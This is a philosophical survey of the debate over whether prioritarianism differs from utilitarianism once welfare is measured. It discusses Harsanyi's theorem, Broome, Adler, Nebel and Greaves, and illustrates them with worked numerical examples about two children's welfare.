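If an amount of welfare is whatever counts when we weigh gains and losses, we can look for it in two kinds of weighing. We weigh a possible gain to a child against a possible loss to the same child, and we weigh one child's gain against the other child's loss. In both, vNM utility determines how the gain compares with the loss. In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, Broome (1992) extends this strategy to weighing good at different times. The more kinds of weighing use the same numbers, the more reason we have to think that those numbers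 measure welfare.

Suppose that they do. If the left-hand column of the table is correct, w measures welfare and the suburb contains more of it. If the right-hand column is correct, w* measures welfare, because w* is −1/w with a different unit and zero point, and the city contains more of it. Either way, the outcome with the greater total is better and g is a straight line. A parent who chose the city may have chosen rightly, and been wrong only in describing a larger gain as a smaller one with extra weight.

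### From utility to welfare

The theorem is about vNM utility, and its premises do not require vNM utility to measure welfare. The claim that it does is Bernoulli's hypothesis, which a prioritarian can deny while accepting everything else. Harsanyi thought that his theorem supported utilitarianism directly, because he took a person's vNM utility to express the "subjective importance" of their goals. Broome counts him among the economists misled by the word "utility". Amartya Sen objected that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism, and John Weymark later formalised the objection.

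Bernoulli argued that because money brings diminishing benefits, $100 for certain might be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing. He showed that expected utility theory doesn't require neutrality about risks to money. Broome observes that it doesn't require neutrality about risks to welfare either, but Bernoulli kept assuming this neutrality, and the assumption remained at the foundation of the theory for two centuries.

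Arrow's use of squares still works after Harsanyi's theorem. A prioritarian can say that welfare is the square of vNM utility, then use the square root of welfare both to evaluate a person's prospects and to add up welfare across people. This is consistent with the theorem, but it applies the same square root in two places, and we can remove it from both by measuring welfare by vNM utility itself, as Broome does. Broome's measure is therefore simpler, which is a reason to prefer it but doesn't prove that it is correct.

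A prioritarian might explain why the curve appears twice by saying that a gain at a low level is worth more whether we are comparing two people or two ways one person's life could turn out. But this makes the weight part of what is good for the person, while Parfit thought of it as moral. He confirmed to Rabinowicz that priority weights do not affect how good a prospect is for someone. Rabinowicz concludes that prioritarians should accept Bernoulli's hypothesis and reject ex ante Pareto instead. Broome's argument is therefore strongest against prioritarians who want to keep ex ante Pareto.

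Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest another way to support Bernoulli's hypothesis. If the theorem's premises are true and everyone counts equally, then the same utility curve applies to everyone, so there is one correct attitude to risk. That is hard to believe, since we might have expected the correct attitude to vary from person to person. But if a single attitude has to be correct for everyone, risk neutrality stands out because it treats gains and losses symmetrically.

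This argument is at best supplementary, because being neutral about w and being neutral about w* are different attitudes. Symmetry is a reason to prefer one of them only if we already know which gains and losses are equal in size.

Broome has also considered the possibility that welfare has no definite sizes until we define them. On this view, Bernoulli's hypothesis can serve as a definition, and prioritarians would then have no independent facts about size to appeal to. But they could propose a different definition, so we would still need a reason to choose this one. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) argues that one of Broome's proposals for getting sizes out of expected utility theory lacks a compelling moral justification.

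Broome does not claim to have refuted prioritarianism. He writes that prioritarians can reject Harsanyi's conclusion, but must then give some other account of amounts of welfare. Someone confident that equality of welfare matters could also take the theorem as evidence against Bernoulli's hypothesis. In *Utilitarian metaphysics?* (1991), Broome notes that deriving the utilitarian principle of distribution from a theory of personhood can either support the principle or weaken the case for the theory.

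### Jensen's version

The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen developed Broome's argument in 1996 by asking what any measure of welfare has to do. As Rabinowicz explains it, the reasoning starts from the standard view of measurement, on which numbers only represent relations that hold whether or not we use numbers. So if two measures are really different, one must represent a relation that the other doesn't.

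A prioritarian who accepts the theorem's premises and denies Bernoulli's hypothesis has two measures of how good a prospect is for a child, one in welfare and one in vNM utility. The prospect's welfare value is the level of welfare at which g(w) equals its expected value under the prospect. If g(w) is −1/w, the expected value of g(w) for an even chance of a life at 10 or 20 is −0.075, so the gamble's welfare value is 13⅓. A certain life at 14 is therefore better than the gamble on both measures, and a certain life at 13 is worse on both. The two measures put every pair of prospects in the same order, so the order cannot be what distinguishes them.

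The difference might lie in how changes are ranked. We could order changes by how much better they are for the child, and separately by how much they contribute to the goodness of the outcome. A prioritarian could say that rising from 20 to 25 is better for a child than rising from 9 to 10, but that the rise from 9 to 10 contributes more. The two orderings would give the same ranking of outcomes for the child and still represent different facts. Rabinowicz grants that this would answer Jensen, but doubts that we can make such comparisons well enough to construct both orderings.

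Fairly rough comparisons would be enough in the case of Nagel's children. Someone who could say only that the healthy child would gain much more could rule out w*, on which that child gains slightly less. Deciding between w and a measure that curves only a little would take far finer judgements, so Jensen's doubt is more serious for settling the exact degree of priority than for settling whether there is any.

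Broome could still ask what we are judging when we say that the healthy child's gain is much larger. If we are judging how much the gain ought to count, we have not found an independent basis for measuring its size. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several other possible bases, but point out that most of them rely on further assumptions, such as that a person's lifetime welfare is the sum of their welfare over time.

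### Equal weights, and Broome's change of mind

The proof gave the children weights a and b, and the premises don't require these weights to be equal. Suppose Bernoulli's hypothesis is true and w measures welfare, but the second child's weight is six times the first's. The city then scores 0.75 + 6 × 0.25 = 2.25 and the suburb scores 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2. The parent chooses the city without any priority function, because they care more about the second child. If the children swapped places, so that the second was the healthy one, the same parent would choose the suburb by a wide margin.

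In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome finds a similar gap in an argument by the economists Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou. They argued that moving money from rich to poor increases total welfare because money has diminishing marginal utility. Broome replies that diminishing marginal utility is a comparison of benefits within one person's life, and implies nothing about how those benefits compare with benefits to somebody else.

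To get from the theorem to utilitarianism, we therefore need both Bernoulli's hypothesis and impartiality, the premise that it makes no difference which people are at which levels of welfare. Utilitarians and prioritarians both accept impartiality, but it makes sense only if we can compare one person's level of welfare with another's.

Broome tried to do without the extra premise in *Weighing goods*. According to Rabinowicz, he held that the size of a benefit is just how much it counts towards the goodness of the outcome. If the second child's gains count for six times as much, they are six times as large, and there is no further question about whether the weights are equal. This is the strongest form of the view that priority has no content apart from the measure. It implies that anyone who says a smaller gain counts for more is confused, whatever their reason for the extra weight.

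But this account also makes favouritism impossible to describe. We want to say that the parent gives the second child's gains six times their proper weight, but on this account those gains are six times as large. By 1999 Broome had changed his mind for this kind of reason. He thought it made sense to say that the same amount of good would be better if it went to one person rather than another, and wrote, "I now think this whole approach to interpersonal comparisons of good must be mistaken". In the book he was then writing, he used a different account of comparisons between people and added a premise of impartiality.

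The change matters for prioritarians because, if it makes sense for a gain's size to differ from how much it counts, they can say that priority is another case of this, in which the weight depends on how well off a person is instead of who they are. But we can detect the parent's favouritism by having the children swap places, since an impartial parent would rank the outcomes the same way afterwards. No such test can distinguish priority from a different measure of welfare, because adding up g(w) and adding up w* give the same ranking in every case.

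Broome's later challenge in *Lessons from economics* is more modest. He accepts that someone could be a prioritarian, but says they must explain how their measure of welfare leaves room for valuing equality. The natural measure is vNM utility, and anyone who uses it and accepts the theorem's premises has to give up priority.

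## The view that the measure must be fixed first

Broome challenged prioritarians to explain where the sizes of gains come from, if not from how much the gains count. Matthew Adler answers that they come from an account of welfare, which we need before we can rank any outcomes. As Nebel describes Adler's method, a measure turns each outcome into a list of welfare numbers, and a separate rule ranks the lists. We first choose the measure by thinking about what makes a life go well, and then choose the rule, which includes deciding whether to add up w or g(w).

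### A measure shaped to fit a ranking

We get w* = 100 − 1000/w by starting from a prioritarian's ranking and finding numbers whose plain sum reproduces it, and nobody would arrive at it by thinking about what is good for children. Adler's side calls it rigged for this reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a measure should also be plausible as a measure of welfare in its own right.

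Since w and w* assign different sizes to the same gains, evidence about those sizes can rule one of them out. Suppose we learn, on grounds independent of the choice between city and suburb, that the healthy child would gain five times as much as the other. Then w* is false. The plain sum of w* still matches the prioritarian's ranking, but a utilitarian has no reason to rank outcomes by a false measure of welfare. Once we settle on w, utilitarians and prioritarians disagree about Pigou-Dalton transfers, whichever priority function the prioritarians use.

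The charge of rigging is about how someone arrived at a measure, so it can't show that w* is false. Independent evidence might favour w*, and then Nagel was wrong to suppose that the healthy child would gain more. But a prioritarian could ask the same question about the new measure. Suppose two people are at 60 and 40 on w*. Moving them both to 50 leaves the plain sum unchanged, but a prioritarian about w* would prefer the move. To build this further priority into the measure, we would need another measure, g(w*), and our only reason to adopt it would be that it includes the priority.

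Prioritarians can also choose a measure to suit their view. Someone who ranks outcomes by the plain sum of a positive measure v could define w as v² and then claim to be adding up √w. They would sound like a prioritarian without changing how they rank any outcomes.

### Two orderings of changes

Rabinowicz grants that prioritarians can answer Jensen if there are two ways to order the changes in a person's life. One ordering, R, ranks changes by how much they benefit the person, and the other, R′, ranks them by how much they contribute to overall goodness. Either ordering also determines which of two lives is better, because one life is better than another if moving to it ranks above moving back.

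To turn an ordering of changes into a measure, we pick one life as a starting point and give every other life a number for the size of the change from that life to it. Here are the levels in Nagel's case, starting from 9, for a prioritarian who accepts w and uses −1/w (multiplied by 1,000).

| Level | Size of the change from 9, by R | Size of the change from 9, by R′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11.1 |
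| 20 | 11 | 61.1 |
| 25 | 16 | 71.1 |

The numbers rise in both columns, so the two measures rank who is better off in the same order, but they differ on which child's gain is larger. If both orderings are real, w and w* each represent something, but only w represents welfare.

R′ is easier to find than R. If the ranking of outcomes is separable and the children count equally, we can recover R′ from how the parent ranks outcomes. Choosing the city shows that the parent thinks the rise from 9 to 10 contributes more than the rise from 20 to 25. R has to come from judgements about what is better for one person, because a measure recovered from the parent's choices would just be R′ again.

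Rabinowicz doubts that our comparisons are fine enough. To see why, we can ask which level is halfway between 9 and 25, meaning that the rise from 9 to that level is the same size as the rise from there to 25.

| Measure of the changes | Halfway level |
|---|---|
| w | 17 |
| √w | 16 |
| ln w | 15 |
| −1/w | 13.2 |

A prioritarian who uses the square root must think that the halfway point for the child is 17, but that half of the possible contribution to overall goodness is reached at 16. Anyone whose judgements about lives are too coarse to separate 16 from 17 can't tell whether they are this sort of prioritarian or a utilitarian with a slightly different measure. With −1/w the two points are much further apart, so coarser judgements can separate them. Fixing the whole curve also requires finding the midpoint between 9 and 17, then between 17 and 25, and so on.

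Rabinowicz avoids the problem by taking the sizes of gains from risk. Other candidates for R don't need to begin there.

### Comparing gains directly

The most obvious way to fix the measure is to ask how much better one life is than another. Any gain can serve as the unit. A parent might count the second child's gain from the special treatment as one unit, then ask how many such gains would equal the first child's gain from the suburb.

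Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, builds his measure from a ranking of welfare differences and a ranking of lotteries over lives, and links the two with a Bernoulli axiom. Because he ranks differences separately, Bernoulli's hypothesis is a further claim that could be false. It would be true by definition if the sizes of gains came only from the ranking of lotteries.

Broome worried that such comparisons may already be judgements about how much a gain ought to count. A parent who thinks it urgent to help the disabled child may for that reason call the treatment a large gain.

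One check is to ask the parent whether a rise from 9 to 10 or a rise from 20 to 25 would improve a single child's life more. If the parent says the second, and still chooses the city when there are two children, the parent is giving priority to what they regard as the smaller gain. If the answer changes once the other child is mentioned, it wasn't independent of the moral ranking. This check can show that a parent is confused, but it can't make the answers precise enough to settle on one priority function.

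### Adding up the parts of a life

Hedonists think that a person's welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, which suggests a more definite unit, such as an hour of pleasure at a given intensity. If an hour of one pleasure is as good for someone as two hours of another, we can say that the first is twice as intense. We can use duration to fix the scale in this way provided that each hour at a given intensity adds the same amount to the person's welfare.

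The philosopher Simon Knutsson doubts that quantities of pleasure and suffering have enough structure to be added up. He also doubts that claims about how pleasant something is are factual claims rather than value judgements. If he is right about the second point, measuring welfare already involves value judgements, but they need not be judgements about distribution. Someone can judge that one hour was better for a person than another without taking a position on whether that person's hour should count for more than somebody else's.

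*The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) extends the idea beyond pleasure using the theory of extensive measurement, which explains how we measure length. Three rods of equal length, laid end to end, match a rod three times as long. The arithmetic of lengths depends on this way of joining rods and on certain facts about it. For example, adding the same length to each of two rods never changes which is longer. Nebel asks whether we can join lives, or parts of lives, in a similar way.

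One of his proposals is to join stretches of a life, so that the welfare in ten years is the welfare in the first five plus the welfare in the next five. To test the children's numbers, we could find a stretch that makes a life at 9 as good as a life at 10 when added to it, and then see how much of that stretch would raise a life from 20 to 25. If it takes five copies, w is right about the two gains, and if nine-tenths of a copy is enough, w* is right. We would need to know only what is better for a person, without considering risk or ranking outcomes.

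This method works only if a stretch of life adds the same amount of welfare wherever it occurs. Nebel thinks that is much less plausible for lives than for rods. Many people think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same stretches in a different order. Years of training to be an astronaut may be worth more if the person later goes to space. The method also implies that enough barely worthwhile stretches would make a better life than any wonderful one, however long.

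Prioritarians have a particular reason to care about the first kind of objection. A comfortable year may be better for someone whose life has been wretched so far than for someone who has always been comfortable. If so, this is a fact about what is good for the person, and w should include it. Priority is whatever extra weight remains after that. A prioritarian who measures welfare by adding up stretches of a life may therefore mistake part of a benefit's value to the person for moral priority.

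Extensive measurement can also be rigged. On any scale without an upper limit, we can define "joining" two things as picking a third whose number is the sum of theirs. If there are enough things to choose from, the axioms then hold trivially, for √w as well as for w. Nebel therefore requires a natural way of joining things. He leaves "natural" vague, and much of the dispute about independent measures depends on what we count as natural.

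### Joining whole lives

Nebel also tries joining whole lives, which avoids having to add up the parts of each one. The most straightforward way is to join people into a population and ask how good that population is. A person's welfare would then be whatever their life contributes to the population's goodness.

This method gives prioritarians the wrong result. On their view, a person at level w contributes g(w), apart from the choice of zero. Because the method starts from the moral ranking, it would return g(w) rather than w as the measure of welfare. Nebel's own objection is that the method makes sense only if totalism is true. Totalism is the view that one population is better than another exactly when it contains more total welfare, and many people who reject it still think that total welfare exists.

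We could ask instead how much welfare each population contains, but this assumes that welfare adds up across people. Density doesn't add up in this way, since making a heap of feathers larger doesn't make it denser than an anvil. Or we could ask how good the lives are for the people living them, in which case adding people isn't like adding lengths. If everyone in one group has a better life than anyone in another, the lives in the first group seem better for the people who live them, however many people the second group contains.

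Another way to fix the measure is to imagine one person living several lives in a row, with no memory of the earlier ones, and ask which sequence would be better for that person. The answer does not depend on the moral ranking. A life would be at zero if adding it to a sequence made the sequence neither better nor worse. This would give Atkinson prioritarians the zero they need, without anyone having to choose it. But it may be impossible for one person to live a second life with no psychological connection to the first. Someone can also reasonably think their own life good and not want to live it again. They might prefer a different life that is just as good, which the method does not allow.

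Nebel concludes only that each of these methods has controversial commitments, not that any of them fails. Even if they all failed, we might still be able to compare the children's gains, which is all a utilitarian needs when the same people exist in every outcome. Someone who denies that there is any total amount of welfare can still say that one child stands to gain five times as much as the other.

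### Adler's extended preferences

Adler's earlier project, *Well-Being and Equity*, derives the measure from preferences over life histories. A life history is the life of a particular person in a particular outcome. These preferences are called extended preferences, an idea that comes from Harsanyi. Besides ranking outcomes, as she does with ordinary preferences, Zelda can rank being Arthur, an Epicurean philosopher, against being Bob, a Lutheran preacher. Adler counts only preferences that are fully informed, rational and self-interested. The self-interest requirement excludes preferences about things that don't affect the welfare of the person whose life it is.

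Harsanyi asked Zelda to imagine that she might turn out to be either Arthur or Bob. Voorhoeve, in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of the finished book, explains that Adler rejects this because Zelda can't become Arthur. If she took on his body, memories and desires, she would no longer exist. Adler instead asks her to judge Arthur's prospects as his guardian would, and then to compare Arthur's life with Bob's directly. Voorhoeve suggests that Zelda could imagine she has amnesia and will soon discover which of them she has been all along. But he thinks Adler's conclusion still holds if personal identity or self-concern depends on continuing memories and values, because an amnesiac Zelda would share so few of these with either man.

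If Zelda's preferences over lotteries on life histories obey expected utility theory, they yield numbers that fix the unit of welfare and so the sizes of differences in it. Adler sets zero at non-existence. Like Broome, he therefore uses risk to measure differences in welfare. He then applies g as a separate step and gives up ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect that is better for everyone must be better overall. In this version of his view, he disagrees with Broome less about how to measure welfare than about whether that principle is true.

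Harsanyi thought that everyone's rational extended preferences would be the same. Adler thinks they will differ, because people have different views of the good life. He counts one life history as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every evaluator's numbers. He requires the same unanimity for comparisons of differences in welfare and for the final ranking of outcomes.

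There may therefore be no fact about which of Nagel's children stands to gain more. Suppose two evaluators assign the following numbers to the first and second child.

| | City | Suburb | Gains (first child in suburb, second in city) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | (20, 10) | (25, 9) | 5 and 1 |
| Second evaluator | (70, 20) | (80, 8.9) | 10 and 11.1 |

The two evaluators disagree about which gain is larger, so on Adler's rule the gains are incomparable. The plain sum can't rank the two moves either, because the suburb has the higher total on the first set of numbers (34 to 30) and the city has the higher total on the second (90 to 88.9). But a prioritarian who uses −1/w can choose the city, which scores higher on both the first set (−0.1500 to −0.1511) and the second (−0.064 to −0.125). Priority can therefore sometimes settle a choice even where the facts about welfare are unsettled.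 A milder prioritarian who uses the square root can't rank the moves, because the suburb scores higher on the first set and the city scores higher on the second.

Voorhoeve worries that real disagreement about the good life would leave too many lives incomparable for anyone to rank policies. He suggests exploring a public standard of welfare that doesn't claim to be the correct view of the good life. In health economics, for example, we could give death at a young age the value 0 and 90 healthy years the value 1. To value a life with some condition, we would find the gamble between those two outcomes that a person considers just as good as living 90 years with the condition. The life's value would be the probability of the healthy life in that gamble. An Epicurean might then give a low value to a life without the ability to feel pleasure, while a Lutheran might give it a high one.

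The case for such a standard is partly moral, since it involves treating different views of life fairly. But the standard isn't rigged in the sense that matters here, because someone could adopt it without having any opinion about how to weigh gains to the worse off.

### Just noticeable differences

In the nineteenth century the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit that seems to need neither lotteries nor judgements about whole lives. He took the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive, and treated all such increases as equal, whoever has them. To measure a gain, we count the noticeable steps it contains. If there are five steps between 20 and 25 and one between 9 and 10, the count supports w. If there are about ten and eleven respectively, it supports w*.

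Counting steps doesn't require a moral judgement, but we still need a reason to treat every step as the same amount of welfare. Some people notice finer differences than others. If one child notices twice as many gradations of comfort as the other, the same change in comfort counts as twice as large a gain for that child. The economists Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa accept a version of this result. They assume that when a choice affects only one person, two options differ in the overall ranking exactly when that person notices a difference between them. This leads them to a weighted sum in which people who can notice smaller differences count for more.

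The economist Yew-Kwang Ng used noticeable steps in 1975 to argue for the plain sum. His main premise is that if at least half the people affected prefer one outcome and nobody prefers the other, the first is better. Suppose one unit of w is the smallest difference either child can notice, and the first child gains 1 while the second loses 0.9. The first child prefers the change and the second doesn't notice the loss, so on Ng's premise the change is an improvement, however badly off the second child is. A noticeable step must therefore count the same at every level, which rules out a priority function.

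A prioritarian can accept Ng's unit and reject his premise. Starting from the city, (20, 10), we could make this change five times in a row:

(20, 10) → (21, 9.1) → (22, 8.2) → (23, 7.3) → (24, 6.4) → (25, 5.5).

The second child doesn't notice any single step, but would notice the difference between 10 and 5.5. If each step is an improvement, so is the whole series, and the total does rise from 30 to 30.5. A prioritarian who uses −1/w objects to the first step because it lowers the score from −0.1500 to −0.1575. On this view, a loss that the child can't detect is still a loss. Ng thinks the intuitions behind such objections are mistaken. But he and the prioritarian can agree on the size of every gain and loss, so a better way of counting steps wouldn't settle their disagreement.

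### Rival principles for the same gains

An independent measure of welfare gives prioritarianism a meaning without making it true, because utilitarians can use the same measure to state their own principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Difference Comparison. On this principle, when a choice affects only two people and they want different outcomes, the better outcome is the one favoured by the person with more welfare at stake. If the stakes are equal, the outcomes are equally good. Anyone who accepts Difference Comparison, which competes directly with Pigou-Dalton, must rank outcomes by the plain sum of welfare, given the assumptions about welfare that both sides share.

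Adler therefore needs a separate moral argument for priority. He thinks each person has a claim to the outcome that is better for them. In an example that Voorhoeve reports, Arthur and Bob can end up with welfare levels of 8 and 3, respectively, or 9 and 2, so each has 1 unit at stake. Adler thinks that Bob's claim is stronger because Bob is worse off, and that respecting the separateness of persons requires us to care about who gets the unit.

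In this example, Arthur and Bob have equal stakes, so any effect of a person's level of welfare on the strength of their claim would decide which outcome is better. A utilitarian can accept the framework of claims but deny that level affects their strength. Arthur's and Bob's claims would then be equally strong, and the two outcomes equally good.

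## The view that the dispute is about words

Harsanyi took his theorem to show that the better outcome is the one with more total welfare. In the 1970s Amartya Sen objected that it establishes only that overall goodness is a sum of people's vNM utilities. The theorem doesn't contradict someone who claims that goodness is a curved function of people's welfare, because they need not mean vNM utility by "welfare". Any increasing function of a child's vNM utility ranks that child's possible lives in the same order, and Harsanyi had given no reason to think that vNM utility, rather than another of these functions, measures how much better one life is than another.

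In 2017, the philosopher Hilary Greaves re-examined this exchange in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, which quotes Harsanyi's reply. Harsanyi said that Sen wanted to rank policies by adding up vNM utilities, as a utilitarian would, while refusing to call those utilities welfare. He described this as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen had already written an imaginary conversation in which one character asks what welfare numbers could mean if they aren't vNM numbers. The other answers that they express his own views, reached by introspection, about how well off people are and how large the gaps between them are.

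Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's criticism without examining it further, while those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it. The economist John Weymark's 1991 survey, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, made the criticism better known. Weymark puts "weighted utilitarian" in quotation marks when he describes Harsanyi's results. He later conceded in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he didn't accept their proposal for answering Sen.

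### A word without one definite meaning

Greaves thinks Harsanyi was right not to grasp Sen's point, because it has no content. She suggests that the two men may have had different standards for when a question is meaningful. Harsanyi argued as if a quantity is meaningful only if there is a procedure for measuring it, and choices under risk provide one for welfare. Sen thought we could understand amounts of welfare by introspection, with no further explanation. Greaves rejects both standards. The first would rule out good physics, since nobody can define mass by a measurement without already using the concept of force or a similar one. Under the second, too many questions would count as meaningful. Someone who asks whether the prime minister's house is "blorg", a word nobody has used before, doesn't give the question a meaning by claiming to detect the answer through introspection.

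Greaves's own account relies on words whose use settles only part of their meaning. Newtonian physicists said that an object's mass is the same at every speed, and also that mass times velocity gives its momentum. According to special relativity, no quantity does both. Rest mass stays the same but gives the wrong momentum at high speeds, while relativistic mass gives the right momentum but increases with speed. Greaves follows the philosopher Hartry Field, who argued that there is no fact about which of these the Newtonians meant. A modern textbook that defines "mass" as rest mass therefore settles a question that their usage had left open.

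She suggests that "welfare" (her word is "well-being") was in the same state before the 1940s. People's use of the word settled which lives are better for the person living them, but perhaps not how much better. There are three possibilities, and Harsanyi's theorem means something different under each.

| What "welfare" meant before decision theory | What follows if the theorem's premises are true |
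|---|---|
| A quantity that agrees with vNM utility about the sizes of gains | Utilitarianism is true, apart from the weights given to different people |
| A quantity that disagrees with vNM utility about those sizes | Utilitarianism is false |
| No single quantity, but several candidates of both kinds | Utilitarianism was neither true nor false until someone made the word more precise |

Sen and Weymark worried that the second row might be correct, and complained that Harsanyi had assumed the first. Greaves uses the third to defend him. If the meaning of "welfare" was indeterminate, Harsanyi was free to stipulate that welfare agrees with vNM utility and then ask whether utilitarianism, so understood, is true. He should have said that he was stipulating, but he had neither made a doubtful assumption nor changed the subject.

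A stipulation of this kind must choose a meaning that existing usage allows, so that it settles open cases without reversing settled ones. Nobody could eradicate poverty by defining "the eradication of poverty" as owning a powerful particle accelerator. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had something similar in mind when they compared utility to temperature, which began as little more than an ordering from colder to hotter and acquired definite intervals as thermometry developed.

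If both w and w* are permissible meanings of "welfare", then the sentence "the healthy child would gain more" is true on one and false on the other, so it is neither true nor false as it stands. Whether a parent who uses −1/w accepts the Pigou-Dalton principle also depends on which measure we mean by "welfare". Such a parent thinks that moving one unit of w from the first child to the second is an improvement, but that moving one unit of w* makes no difference.

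### The case for indeterminacy

Greaves is more confident that the question is one of meaning than about the answer. To choose between the three possibilities, she uses two standards that philosophers of language often apply. A good interpretation of a word makes most of what people say with it true, or at least reasonable to believe. It should also pick out a fairly natural quantity, not one invented to fit. By the first standard, "welfare" must involve sizes and not just an order, since everyone agrees that a hundred dollars does more for a person who is barely getting by than it would if that person were comfortable. But this doesn't help us choose between w and w*, because if the benefit of money diminishes on w, it diminishes even faster on w*.

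She knew of only three ways to fix the sizes without going through vNM utility. Two assume that welfare is happiness. We could count steps of happiness, much as Edgeworth did, or use whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness, such as the firing rate of some type of neuron. The third is to divide a life into components such as health, education and housing, and look for values for each that add up to the welfare of the whole life. This works only if the value of one component doesn't depend on the others, which she thought implausible for components like these.

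The physical measures may be more natural than vNM utility, but Greaves doubts that they fit our use of the word "welfare". There might be many more distinguishable levels between two happy states than between two miserable ones, even though people would ordinarily call the two differences equal. vNM utility comes from judgements about which prospects are better, so it must have some connection with how much a change matters. She tentatively concludes that "welfare" either agreed with vNM utility all along or was indeterminate.

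Her list of rivals is now out of date. Nebel's proposals for joining lives and Adler's direct ranking of welfare differences both fix sizes without starting from risk. But unless one of the candidates fits our usage better than the rest, adding more of them just gives the word more possible meanings.

Fleurbaey and Mongin tried to answer Sen by adding to the mathematics a second measure of welfare, independent of vNM utility, and axioms that require the two to agree. Greaves objects that calling a new symbol "welfare" doesn't give it a meaning. If nothing in how we use the word picks out a second quantity, the axioms don't describe anything.

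### One curve for risk and for priority

In slides for a talk in Jerusalem, Greaves (2016), in *Primitivist prioritarianism*, described a form of prioritarianism that avoids the conflict with ex ante Pareto. It starts from a measure w that doesn't come from risk or from any other ranking, and applies one concave function f twice. If outcome j has probability p_j and gives person i a welfare of w_ij, the value of the prospect for that person is

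V_i = Σ_j p_j f(w_ij),

and its overall value is the sum of these:

V = Σ_i V_i = Σ_i Σ_j p_j f(w_ij).

The first formula makes f(w) the person's vNM utility, so the second is the sum of everyone's expected vNM utility. A utilitarian who measures welfare by vNM utility uses the same sum, so the two views must rank every outcome and every prospect alike.

Suppose the mother of Nagel's children is a primitivist prioritarian who uses the function −1/w, and their father takes w* to be the measure of welfare and sums it without weights. Both choose the city. They then hear that a clinic might open in the suburb, which would raise the second child there from 9 to 10. If the chance is exactly 10 per cent, the mother scores both places at −0.15 and the father scores both at 50. Above 10 per cent, both parents prefer the suburb.

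Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, argues that this is an entirely different theory from "technical" prioritarianism, which applies the concave function to vNM utility itself. She thinks prioritarians adopted the technical version because critics such as Broome pressed them to say what their welfare numbers measured, and vNM utility was a respectable answer. But the intuition that the worse off should come first was about welfare, and she argues that it doesn't support giving priority to people with low vNM utility. Sen had written in 1976 that a curved function of vNM utilities "would have been grotesque" and that nobody was proposing one.

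We can see which disagreements could be verbal by comparing two options. The first gives an even chance that both children live at level 10 or both live at level 20. Under the second, both live at level 14 for certain.

| | Better for each child | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| Mother (primitivist prioritarian, using −1/w) | 14 for certain | 14 for certain |
| Father (adds up w*) | 14 for certain | 14 for certain |
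| Technical prioritarian (w is vNM utility, priority follows −1/w) | Gamble | 14 for certain |
| Utilitarian who adds up w and is neutral about risks to it | Gamble | Gamble |
| Utilitarian who adds up w, but judges each child's prospects by −1/w | 14 for certain | Gamble |

Only the first two rows match. The last row shows that a utilitarian can violate ex ante Pareto too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if Bernoulli's hypothesis is false and the same curve governs both risk and priority, the prioritarian satisfies ex ante Pareto and the utilitarian who adds up w doesn't. So the claim that the dispute is about words applies to the mother and father, but not to everyone who calls themselves a prioritarian or a utilitarian.

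Greaves raises the objection that the mother's view differs from utilitarianism only in terminology, and agrees with it. She still recommends the view to people who can't give up the Pigou-Dalton principle after considering the alternatives, because it lets them keep the principle without the drawbacks of the technical version.

Greaves's complaint differs from Broome's. Broome objected that prioritarianism has too little meaning without an account of amounts of welfare. Greaves thinks the mother's theory has enough meaning, because it is the father's theory in different words. The problem Broome raised would also affect utilitarianism, since Bentham's instruction to add up welfare is indeterminate if "welfare" is.

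Broome himself comes close to this in a 2008 passage that Greaves quotes. He doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another, and says that utilitarianism needs one. Greaves thinks he may be suggesting that our concept of a person's good gives only an order, without amounts. If so, defining amounts by vNM utility would revise the concept, whereas on her account it only makes the concept more precise.

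### Two parents who agree on every ranking

The mother thinks that the first child stands to gain more than the second, and the father thinks the opposite. If this is only a difference in vocabulary, it shouldn't affect anything else they believe. But we might expect it to affect their beliefs about prudence, claims and compensation.

The two parents agree on what advice to give each child about risk, and they would accept the same gambles on the child's behalf. Both think an even chance of 10 or 20 is worth 13⅓ for certain. They differ only over whether the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

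They also agree that the second child has the stronger claim, in Adler's sense. The mother thinks it is stronger because that child is worse off, despite having less to gain. The father thinks it is stronger because that child has more to gain. People often disagree about reasons in this way while agreeing about what to do.

Parfit's distinction between egalitarians and prioritarians depends on a difference of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem on which any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total welfare minus a measure of inequality. We get the mother's ranking if inequality is 3.3 in the city and 7.5 in the suburb, because the city then scores 30 − 3.3 = 26.7 and the suburb 34 − 7.5 = 26.5. An egalitarian who reasoned this way would rank every outcome as she does but, unlike her, would object to the gap between the children. If agreement on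 every ranking made a dispute verbal, this one would be verbal too.

Greaves can accept that it isn't enough. The egalitarian and the mother use the same measure, w, and disagree about why the city is better. The mother and father have no agreed measure for stating their disagreement, and Greaves argues that nothing in our use of "gain" gives them one.

McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, avoids the problem by defining priority by how risky prospects are ranked, without measuring welfare. On such a definition, either both parents believe in priority or neither does. But the definition leaves out what Parfit meant when he said that equal benefits matter more at lower levels, since that claim is about the sizes of benefits.

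The parents can differ more sharply over compensation. They agree on what would fully compensate the first child for living at 20 instead of 25, because it only has to bring the child up to 25. But suppose two people have suffered losses through somebody else's fault, one falling from 25 to 20 and the other from 10 to 9, and £600 is to be divided between them in proportion to their losses. Measured by w, the losses are 5 and 1, so the first person gets £500. Measured by w*, they are 10 and 11.1, so the first person gets about £284. Since the parents rank outcomes identically, they disagree about this division only if they think people are owed something for their losses even when paying it doesn't produce the best outcome.

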